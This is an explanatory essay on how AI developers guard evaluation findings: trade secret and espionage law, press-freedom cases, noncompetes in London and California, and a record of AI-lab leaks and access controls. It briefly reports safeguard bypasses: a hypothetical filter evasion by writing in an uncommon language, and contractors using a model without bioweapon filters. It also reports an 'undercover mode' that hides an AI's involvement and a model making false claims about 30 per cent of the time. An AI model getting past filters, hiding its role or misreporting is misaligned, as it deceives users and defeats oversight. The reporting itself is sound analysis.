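Prosecutors can use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, as they did against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Starting in 2022, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. To avoid detection, he pasted text into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files. At the time he had undisclosed ties to two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

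Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in a civil suit. But they did not have to show that a Chinese company used Google's material, because copying or keeping stolen secrets with the required intent is itself a crime. Prosecutors can also obtain search warrants, whereas xAI depended on Li for his password.

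Criminal cases over AI secrets have continued since then. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer who they say hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

The intent requirement makes the 1996 Act hard to use against people who leak findings as a warning. For theft, the defendant must intend someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and must intend or know that the owner will suffer harm. For espionage, the defendant must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one. An employee who posts K's scores because they think the public should see them probably meets neither requirement. Ding's conviction is therefore little guide to what would happen to a whistleblower, though it may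 well frighten potential whistleblowers.

### Which findings about K would count as trade secrets

The testers' method for getting the virus plan from K probably qualifies as a trade secret. A rival could use it to get better biology results from its own models without paying specialists for three weeks of work, and that advantage would disappear if everyone had the method.

The method's danger does not strengthen the legal claim. If the prompts worked only for weapons and had no lawful use, they would be at least as hazardous, but the developer would find it harder to show that secrecy gave them economic value. The virus plan is the layer that most needs to stay secret, but it has the same problem because few legitimate businesses would pay for it.

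The bare verdict that K crossed a threshold is a weaker candidate for trade secret protection than the method. Before K's release, the verdict may have some value because rivals could learn from it how far the developer has got, though not how to get there. After the release, skilled outsiders can buy access to K and run their own tests, although K's safeguards may hide its full ability for a while. If the developer publishes the verdict in K's system card, it gives up any trade secret claim to it.

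Suppose that users can get past K's filter on biology questions by writing in an uncommon language, and that the developer takes two months to fix it. The technical details may be a trade secret, since knowing which designs fail can save a rival time and money. The bare fact that the filter failed is harder to defend as a trade secret. Disclosing it would hurt the developer's reputation, but that harm does not meet the Act's requirement that the information be valuable because other people don't have it. The developer could argue that a rival would use the news to win customers. That argument is weak, because the rival would gain from customers' reaction to a true fact and could not use the fact to build or run anything.

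Contracts protect more information than the Act does. xAI's employment agreement covers any nonpublic information "that a competitor of Company could use to Company's competitive disadvantage", and that wording easily includes an embarrassing failure.

A company that sues over trade secrets has to prove the elements of its claim to a judge, but it faces no such test when it redacts a passage as a trade secret under California's SB 53, or pleads commercial sensitivity to a legislature, as Anthropic did before the British Parliament. A court expected more from xAI when the company challenged another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, according to The American Bazaar. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations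 and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) reported.

### Why courts seldom stop strangers from publishing

If K's scores are a trade secret, a journalist who prints them, knowing that an employee broke a promise by supplying them, could be committing misappropriation as the Act defines it. But the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, makes it very hard to get a court to stop the story.

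In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to forbid Robert Lane, who ran a website about Ford, from publishing any more of the company's internal documents. Anonymous sources had given him the documents, which included material on engine quality and future products. The judge accepted that Lane had probably broken the state's trade secrets statute, since he knew that Ford's employees owed the company a duty of confidentiality. But an order that stops speech in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts allow only in exceptional circumstances. She held that a company's commercial interest was not enough to justify one, though Ford could still seek damages.

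The Supreme Court considered liability after publication in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person had illegally recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union during pay negotiations. A radio host, Frederick Vopper, broadcast the tape, and the officials sued for damages under the wiretapping laws. The court ruled for Vopper by six to three because he had played no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully and broadcast something of public concern. The majority expressly left open whether the same result would follow for trade secrets. Two of the six justices wrote separately to keep the ruling narrow, noting that one official had talked of blowing off people's front porches.

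A finding that K can help someone make a biological weapon is plainly of public concern, and so is the failure of its safeguards. A journalist who published this information without having helped to obtain it unlawfully would have a strong but not certain defence under *Bartnicki*. The defence is more doubtful for publishing the prompts. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that an injunction against posting trade secrets need not violate the First Amendment. The case concerned a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, and the court reasoned that the technical details contributed nothing to public debate. K's developer could make the same argument about its elicitation method. But a lower court lifted the injunction in 2004 because so many people had already posted the program that it was probably no longer secret.

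For the virus plan, a court might accept public safety as a reason for a prior restraint. The nearest precedent is a case the government brought in 1979, in which a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge relied partly on a law that restricts nuclear information. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper published similar material.

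## Noncompete agreements in London and California, and what departing researchers carry

xAI had to persuade a judge that a departing engineer had probably taken its files before it could keep him out of a rival company. A noncompete agreement bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a set time, whether or not the employee took anything. Google DeepMind has reportedly held staff in London to such agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic, both headquartered in San Francisco, cannot do the same to their staff there, although all three compete for the same researchers.

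### Google DeepMind's terms

In April 2025 Business Insider reported, from interviews with former employees, that Google DeepMind was using noncompetes of up to 12 months in Britain. Staff on important projects such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, had to wait months before joining rivals such as OpenAI or Microsoft, and some senior researchers had to wait a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Google typically kept paying their salaries, and seniority helped determine who got the longest paid leave, as HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025) reported. Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025) gives Google's defence that its agreements met market standards and that it applied them selectively. The contracts are not public, so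 outsiders don't know how many people they cover or how often Google waives them.

Garden leave and noncompetes are different, though press reports tend to treat them as the same thing. On garden leave, an employee who has resigned spends the notice period at home on full pay and cannot start another job because they are still employed. A noncompete begins when the employment ends, and English law, unlike the law in France, Germany and Italy, does not require the former employer to pay anything while it lasts. The British government once considered requiring payment, but Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) noted that it appeared to have abandoned the idea.

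English courts presume that a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than is reasonable. Courts accept some noncompetes because confidentiality agreements are hard to police. In *Littlewoods v. Harris* (1977), the Court of Appeal upheld a 12-month restriction on a mail-order executive who wanted to join his employer's main rival. Lord Denning reasoned that it was hard to separate the confidential information in the executive's head from the rest, or to prove that he had passed it on.

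A DeepMind researcher could argue that a one-year noncompete is too long, since AI techniques go out of date quickly. Few researchers are likely to test this in court, because the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) warns that workers may obey even an unenforceable clause for fear of a lawsuit. OpenAI's exit agreements could silence people in the same way.

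The wait can also put off the next employer. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former DeepMind employee asked. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, complained publicly about the terms and advised people "don't sign these contracts", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. But people still leave. In September 2026 Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up valued at $5 billion, hired several DeepMind veterans as "cofounders", according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*.

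### California's ban and its reach abroad

California has refused to enforce most noncompetes since the nineteenth century. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind", with a few exceptions. This applies even if the restriction is short or the employer pays for it. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions, and the law firm Littler says California has only grown more hostile to such clauses since then. One exception that matters to AI companies lets a person who sells a business promise the buyer not to compete with it. A founder who sells a start-up to K's developer might therefore have to stay away from rivals, but the start-up's engineers would not.

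Since 1 January 2024, section 16600.5 has extended the ban to contracts signed elsewhere. An employer that tries to enforce a void noncompete commits a civil violation, even if the employee signed it and worked outside California, and the employee can sue. FW Cook's *California's New Noncompete Statute Has Nationwide Implications* (2023) gives the example of an executive who signs a noncompete in Texas, where it may be valid, and then joins a Californian employer. On its face, the section makes that contract unenforceable.

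Courts outside California can still enforce noncompetes against people who move there. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, lived in New Jersey and had signed a one-year noncompete under Massachusetts law. In 2024 he moved to California to work for a competitor. A federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that barred him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California. A year after section 16600.5 took effect, no California appeals court had ruled on its reach, according to Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law*.

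If a DeepMind researcher in London accepts a job at OpenAI in San Francisco, Section 16600.5 bars Google from enforcing the noncompete. But Google could ask the High Court in London for an injunction, and that court would normally apply English law to an English contract. A Californian court would probably refuse to enforce the injunction, because it conflicts with state policy. A researcher who ignored the injunction would still be in contempt of the English court, and could face a fine or prison on returning to Britain.

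A researcher who moves to OpenAI's London office gets much less help from California law. The California Legislature justified the 2024 law, *CA SB699*, by the state's interest in people whom its employers want to hire "to provide services in California". A researcher who already lives and works in California has the strongest position. Section 925 of the state's Labor Code limits an employer's power to move a dispute to another state's courts, but employees lose this protection if a lawyer represented them when they negotiated the contract (Seyfarth, *Cal-Peculiarities*, 2024).

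### The failed American ban and the British promise

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to ban noncompetes nationwide in April 2024. Its rule would have covered almost all workers and left in place only existing agreements with senior executives. On 20 August, about two weeks before the rule was to take effect, a federal judge in Texas set it aside, ruling that the FTC had no authority to make it. The FTC appealed, but in September 2025 it dropped the appeal and opened a public inquiry into noncompetes instead, so the law still varies from state to state.

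Britain has been considering reform of noncompetes for a decade. According to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*, a 2016 government review concluded that they were "a valuable and necessary tool" for employers. In May 2023 a later government promised to limit them to three months, but it did not do so. The Department for Business and Trade's 2025 paper estimated that noncompetes cover about 5 million employees in Great Britain, typically for six months. Its options included a time limit, an outright ban, and a ban below a salary threshold. The last would not help most AI researchers, but the department also considered combining it with a three-month limit for higher earners. It mentioned technology and AI as fields where noncompetes reportedly hold back competition.

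In September 2026, 22 founders and executives, several of them from AI start-ups, called for an end to lengthy restrictions. They warned that a law targeting only noncompetes could push employers towards long notice periods and garden leave (Koopman 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation so that noncompetes would no longer stop "our most promising startups and scaling firms" from hiring. City lobby groups replied that scrapping the clauses altogether would hurt financial and professional firms (Ingham 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*).

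Burnham's wording leaves open whether the proposed law would help someone who moves from DeepMind to a company as large as OpenAI. The government promised in the Budget to publish more details in "early 2027", according to Crossland Solicitors' *Reforming non-compete clauses* (2026). The current law applies until Parliament changes it.

### Inevitable disclosure

Some American courts have stopped people from taking a new job even when they had not signed a noncompete. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a judge can block the move if the person could not do the new job without relying on a former employer's trade secrets.

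The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's soft drinks business in California and knew its plans for prices, new products and distribution. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which sold the competing drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. PepsiCo sued in Illinois and won an order that kept him out of the new job until May 1995. The appeal court upheld it, reasoning that unless Redmond had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he would rely on PepsiCo's secrets when making decisions about Quaker's drinks. His lack of candour with PepsiCo about the move also influenced the judges.

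A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, had joined its competitor Kwikset. Both companies sold to Home Depot, and Whyte knew Schlage's prices and marketing plans. He too had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. The court said the doctrine would in effect impose a noncompete after the fact, without the employee's consent and in conflict with section 16600. In California an employer therefore needs evidence that someone has misused its secrets or threatens to do so.

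PepsiCo's argument is much stronger for a model evaluator than for a salesman, whose price list expires at the end of the year. An evaluator who has seen which approach works on one model will find it hard to ignore that knowledge when testing the next.

### What an evaluator knows

Evaluation know-how is the skill and knowledge a tester needs to find out what a model can do. Much of it concerns elicitation. An experienced evaluator knows which prompts and tools draw out an ability, how many attempts to allow, and when a model is refusing to give information it has.

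An evaluator also learns which tests give misleading results. A model may do well on a set of biology questions because the answers were in its training data, or badly because the grading program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. This knowledge helps any developer that wants accurate results but is of little use to someone planning an attack.

The most hazardous knowledge a departing researcher carries is which routes to harm a model made easier. Suppose K was no better than a textbook at most stages of the virus plan but unexpectedly good at one. Someone who knows which stage could go straight to it without a copy of the plan or any of K's prompts.

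A developer can search the evaluator's laptop for files that contain these results, but it can't remove the results from her memory and may not know which ones she remembers.

### An evaluator moves to a rival

Asha, a hypothetical evaluator, led the biological tests of model K in San Francisco. She now wants to join a rival developer there, which is about to test its own model, L. California lets her start as soon as she leaves her old job, but her confidentiality agreement still applies.

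At the interview she may describe her training, her published papers, the kind of work she does and how she would design a test of L. She may not reveal K's unpublished scores or the prompts that produced the virus plan. The judge in xAI's suit against OpenAI treated questions about a candidate's past projects as routine. The rival can therefore ask about her work, but it runs a risk if it presses her for her old employer's confidential results.

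On her last day she returns her laptop and keeps no files. Even her own notes on K's tests probably belong to the company.

In her first weeks at the rival, she trains the biologists who will grade L's answers and teaches her colleagues how to calculate the uncertainty in a score. These are general professional skills, which she may use in either city. In *Faccenda Chicken v. Fowler* (1986), the English Court of Appeal held that after a job ends, the employee's implied duty of confidence covers only trade secrets and information of similar sensitivity, not the ordinary knowledge that becomes part of the employee's skill.

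Asha also recommends giving L access to scientific software and counting the best of several attempts. She learned the value of this on K, but researchers have published the same advice, so she can use it.

Then the team gets stuck. L's answers are vague, and Asha remembers a sequence of prompts that solved the same problem with K. She is not allowed to use it, because a trade secret is still protected when someone has memorised it, and this sequence took her old employer three weeks to develop. Her new colleagues may look for their own solution, since independent discovery is lawful. To make a defence of independent discovery credible, the rival should keep Asha out of the work and record how her colleagues reached their answer.

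The hardest decision comes when the rival asks her which stages of virus production to test first. She knows at which stage K was unexpectedly strong. If she tells the team, she breaks her confidentiality agreement, even if the fact has too little commercial value to be a trade secret. If she ranks that stage first without saying why, she is probably still using confidential information, but her old employer would struggle to prove it. If she leaves it off, the rival may release L without testing for a danger she knows is plausible.

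California's SB 53 does not protect her here, because it does not cover disclosures to competitors. She could ask K's developer for permission to share the warning without the method. A company that cares mainly about public safety should be inclined to agree, and she would learn something about its reasons for secrecy from its answer.

In London, K's developer could make Asha wait for up to a year if a court found the restriction reasonable. The delay would protect the prompts for as long as K and L resembled each other. When the year ended, she would still face the same decision about the virus stages, because that knowledge goes out of date more slowly. A noncompete also might not stop her from taking a post at a university with weaker security than the rival's. Because it restricts only who can employ her, the developer would have to rely on the confidentiality agreement to limit what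 she told a new employer.

### How much noncompetes reduce movement

Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that section 16600 helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Engineers in California could take what they knew to a competitor or a start-up, so new ideas spread through the region. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes, so knowledge stayed inside established companies longer. Gilson reasoned that each employer would rather keep its own staff, but that all employers gain if everyone's staff can move. The founders who wrote to the British government in 2026 made much the same point when they called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem". Gilson thought that California acquired its rule largely by historical accident.

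Gilson compared two regions that differ in many ways besides their law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found a better test in Michigan, which had banned noncompetes since 1905. A 1985 state antitrust law repealed the ban, apparently without anyone noticing. In a 2009 study, they used patent records, which name both the inventor and the employer, to see when inventors changed companies. They compared the change in how often inventors moved in Michigan with the change over the same period in other states that did not enforce noncompetes, and adjusted for swings in the car industry.

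After Michigan repealed its ban on enforcing noncompetes, its inventors' mobility fell by 8.1 per cent relative to that of inventors in the comparison states. The fall was about twice as large among inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, and among those whose skills were closely tied to their employer. This is good evidence that noncompetes reduce movement, because Michigan did not change its law in response to inventors' behaviour. But the study covered only people who patented repeatedly, and evaluators of AI models may seldom do so. Because these evaluators are narrow specialists, noncompetes could affect them more than the average inventor.

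Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates elsewhere in the state's computer industry were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that California's noncompete law contributed. But outside the computer industry, Californians did not change jobs more often than other Americans, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

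Evidence on AI developers is more limited. Investors publish counts of moves between these companies, but the counts often rely on online profiles that people update late or not at all. Court records are more reliable for individual moves, but they cover only disputes that reach court, such as xAI's.

### Whether movement makes hazardous findings less safe

An evaluator who changes jobs brings the new employer knowledge of how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. The added risk may be small if that employer has good security and tests its models carefully, but it is larger if the employer releases model weights for anyone to download or has few safeguards. DeepMind's reported terms do not seem to follow this distinction. They depend on seniority and on work on projects such as Gemini, which suggests that Google mainly wants to protect its commercial lead. If it wanted to contain hazardous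 findings, it would have reason to single out people who had seen the results of dangerous capability evaluations, however junior.

Researchers who change employers also spread safety practices. Several senior OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and California law allowed them to compete with their old employer immediately. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published frameworks built on similar thresholds. But the departures also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and competition can push companies to release models sooner.

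Staff who can leave quickly also have more influence over a careless employer. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later, he announced that he was joining Anthropic. A one-year noncompete might have forced him to choose between staying at a company he no longer trusted and giving up a year of safety work.

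Banning noncompetes could make developers more secretive internally. The Department for Business and Trade expects that some employers would tighten information sharing within the business. If K's developer let only three people see the virus results, fewer departing staff could take them to a rival, but fewer people inside could notice that the safeguards were weak or warn anyone about the results.

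On balance, the case for noncompetes as a safety measure is weak. They delay the spread of methods competitors could use, but they do little to contain the most dangerous details, which confidentiality agreements already cover in both places. They also make it harder for safety researchers to leave.

Researchers who leave an AI developer are still not free to speak about everything they know. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over an agreement with the Pentagon, after months of objecting internally, and published a long account in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. In London that November, DeepMind employees complained that their contracts prevented them from speaking publicly about AI, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). A ban on noncompetes would let them move to another developer,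 but they would still have to keep Google's secrets.

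## Anthropic's leaks of March 2026 and the wider record of leaks

Contracts and noncompetes restrain people who know that they hold a secret, so they don't help when a company publishes one by mistake, as Anthropic did twice within a week in March 2026. It first exposed a draft announcement of its most capable model, which included a warning about the model's hacking ability. Five days later, people found that it had released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

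### The draft announcement of Claude Mythos

Anthropic kept blog posts, images and documents for its website in an off-the-shelf content management system. The system made every file public unless someone changed a setting, and staff had not changed it for many unpublished files. These files did not appear on the website, but anyone who knew how to query the system could find and download them without logging in.

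In the Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, Nolan (2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open in this way. The count came from Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge. Accounts differ slightly on who found the files. Fortune reported that Pauwels and Roy Paz, of the security company LayerX, separately located documents, while Quartz wrote that Fortune's reporter identified the data and asked the two researchers to assess it.

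Many of the files were old banners and logos. One image's title referred to an employee's parental leave, and a PDF described a private retreat for European chief executives at an 18th-century English manor. The most sensitive item was a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos, which Anthropic claimed was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Anthropic also warned that such models would soon exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It planned to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their code first.

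The quoted passages contain an assessment of a dangerous ability, but no scores, prompts or software flaws. Anthropic had written the post for publication, so the leak mainly took away its control over the timing. The company announced Mythos in April and withheld the details of thousands of flaws the model had found.

Fortune told Anthropic about the open files on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed public access the same day. Neither Fortune's reports nor Anthropic's quoted statements say when the exposure began, so outsiders can't tell how long the files were open or who else read them. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". It said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture, and confirmed that it was testing a new model.

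### The source code of Claude Code

Claude Code lets Anthropic's models edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic distributes it in a compressed, hard-to-read form through npm, a public registry of software packages. Version 2.1.88, which Anthropic uploaded on 30 March, also contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), this file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage.

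Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, found the map and announced it on X. The archive held about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the version. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that the code was exposed for about three hours. In that time, programmers made tens of thousands of copies. The Hacker News (2026) later counted 82,000 copies of a single public repository.

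The leak exposed dozens of unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working in the background. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes an "undercover mode" that lets Claude Code contribute to public software projects without revealing its involvement. The article suggests that Anthropic may use this mode to test unannounced models without disclosing them. The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, and Anthropic said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

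The same article reports the only internal test result known from either leak. Version 8 of a model code-named Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for an earlier version. Anthropic had also used the name Capybara in the draft about Mythos. The figures wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but a company might well prefer that customers not see them. Without the test questions or a definition of a false claim, readers can't judge how serious the decline was.

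Paz saw a more direct danger, telling Fortune that the code could reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work, which might help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). He also thought that someone had taken a shortcut past the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this. ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step that the team should have automated better and said that the team had since improved the automation. A similar mistake had exposed an early version of the same product in February 2025.

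Anthropic used copyright law to seek removal of the copies. GitHub, which hosted most of them, initially processed takedowns for a network of about 8,100 repositories, some of which held only code that Anthropic had published on purpose. Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Copyright protects a program's text but not its ideas, so a competitor could still learn from the design and write its own version. If someone posted K's virus plan, the developer might likewise get exact copies removed, but not a summary in someone else's words.

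### Leaks through partners, intruders and staff

Developers often have to trust outsiders, and some of the most serious leaks began with them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral posted a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and called the employee "over-enthusiastic". A developer can't recall weights once strangers have copied them, and anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the developer's filters.

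Outsiders can also access a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group guessed the model's online location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI models. Details of how Anthropic had organised its systems in the past probably looked harmless on their own, but they helped the group find a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 organisations.

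Anthropic later disclosed that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's summary of the company's account, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the contractors could use Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The two accounts may describe the same episode, since the dates and the route are similar. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that biological misuse was unlikely and worried more that someone had used the answers to train a rival model.

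Outside evaluators hold secrets from several developers at once. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole an access key for publicly available models from a researcher's poorly secured app in March and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice sooner because its tests routinely produce heavy traffic and odd error messages.

The second incident came closer to exposing evaluation results. In May METR accidentally left open a tool through which a skilled user could query its unpublished data. The data should have covered only public models, but it included some sensitive material from METR's work with nonpublic models or with reasoning that developers hide from users. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. Hackers who were targeting METR at the time had probed the same tool, but METR found no sign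 that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from The New York Times. Executives had decided against an announcement because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, and they believed he was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. They did not tell the FBI either, and nobody outside the company could question their judgment until the Times reported the breach.

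In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. The document is not public, so the public can't judge how sensitive it was. Before his dismissal, Aschenbrenner had warned the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal.

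Smaller mistakes have also exposed unreleased models. In 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left a key on GitHub that could have let strangers query the company's private models for about two months. In 2026 OpenAI briefly showed GPT-5.5 and other unreleased models to some users of its programming tool Codex, according to Value The Markets.

The table sorts these cases by route and includes the thefts at Google and xAI that led to court cases.

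| Route | Date | Organisation | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | February 2025 | Anthropic | Code: an early version of Claude Code |
| Accident | Spring 2025 | xAI | Access: a key to private models |
| Accident | Found 26 March 2026 | Anthropic | Plans, and a general hazardous finding: the Mythos draft |
| Accident | 30–31 March 2026 | Anthropic | Code, plans and one test result: Claude Code |
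| Accident | 2026 | OpenAI | Plans: unreleased models shown in Codex |
| Insider | From 2022 | Google | Plans: technical documents on AI chips and software |
| Insider | Dismissals in April 2024 | OpenAI | Plans (alleged): a document on safety and security |
| Insider | July 2025 | xAI | Code (alleged): files copied by a departing engineer |
| Intruder | Early 2023 | OpenAI | Plans: technical details from an internal forum |
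| Trusted partner | March 2023 | Meta | Weights: LLaMA |
| Trusted partner | January 2024 | Mistral | Weights: an older model |
| Trusted partner | March 2026 | METR | Access: a key to public models |
| Trusted partner | April 2026 | Anthropic | Access: Mythos Preview |
| Trusted partner | May 2026 | METR | Possible hazardous findings: sensitive model data exposed, with no sign that attackers read it |

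### Whether hazardous findings have escaped

Most of these leaks involved product news, code or weights. The clearest hazardous finding to leak was Anthropic's general assessment of Mythos, which the company had intended to publish. No public account shows an outsider obtaining a developer's elicitation methods or the harmful output from a dangerous capability evaluation.

That is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can count undetected leaks, so the record gives no leak rate for the industry or any one company. The record is also biased towards harmless material. A programmer who finds a product's source code may post it for attention, whereas someone who steals a plan for a virus has good reason to keep quiet. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, argued that if a random online group could reach Mythos, China must already have done so. He may be right,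 but he was guessing from one detected case.

Leaked weights or access can also do more damage than a leaked report. A skilled team with K's weights could remove the model's safeguards and repeat the three weeks of testing until it had the virus plan. Keeping the developer's results secret would then achieve very little.

### Access rules

Under a need-to-know rule, staff see a secret only if their work requires it. METR, for example, sorts its data into four levels. The lowest level covers published material, and the second covers unpublished data and keys for public models. The third covers results from nonpublic models and keys to models without their usual safeguards. The highest covers developers' most sensitive business information, including training methods, release dates and internal incidents. METR keeps the upper two levels behind information barriers so that researchers can work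 freely with the rest. METR calls the scheme simplified, but the order of the levels suggests that access rules protect commercial secrets at least as carefully as dangerous ones.

OpenAI used a strict version of need-to-know that it called "information tenting". While it was developing its o1 model in 2024, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which drew on a Financial Times report. One person familiar with the rules complained, "You either had everything or nothing," though OpenAI has since refined them. According to AiNews, the company also kept proprietary technology on offline computers, used fingerprint scanners to control entry to some rooms and required approval for outside internet connections.

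OpenAI reportedly tightened its controls for commercial reasons. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) linked the change to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which OpenAI suspected of training a rival model on ChatGPT's answers. The same controls could protect a hazardous finding, but an outsider who knows only that a project is "tented" can't tell which kind of secret it involves.

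Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to model weights and other sensitive resources. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described limits on how fast data can leave its most sensitive systems. The limits make stealing weights slow and conspicuous because the weights take up several terabytes, but they would hardly delay the theft of K's virus plan, which would fit in an email.

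The company acknowledged that its defences did not cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. This group includes some of the people best placed to steal the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate spies must cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell access to Claude through their own cloud services.

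Logs record who opened or copied what, but companies usually use them to find a leak after it has happened. xAI noticed its engineer's alleged copying 17 days later. Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological filters for about 50,000 people who were rating its models' answers through outside vendors. According to The Next Web, the setting also stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges for review. Anthropic later had a model search the old transcripts, and staff who read the most worrying ones found no clear misuse. But the company concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

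By January 2027, Anthropic hopes to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour. These searches could reveal a thief or a sabotaged model, but also an employee who had collected documents for a regulator or a journalist. OpenAI has reportedly used a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks in this way.

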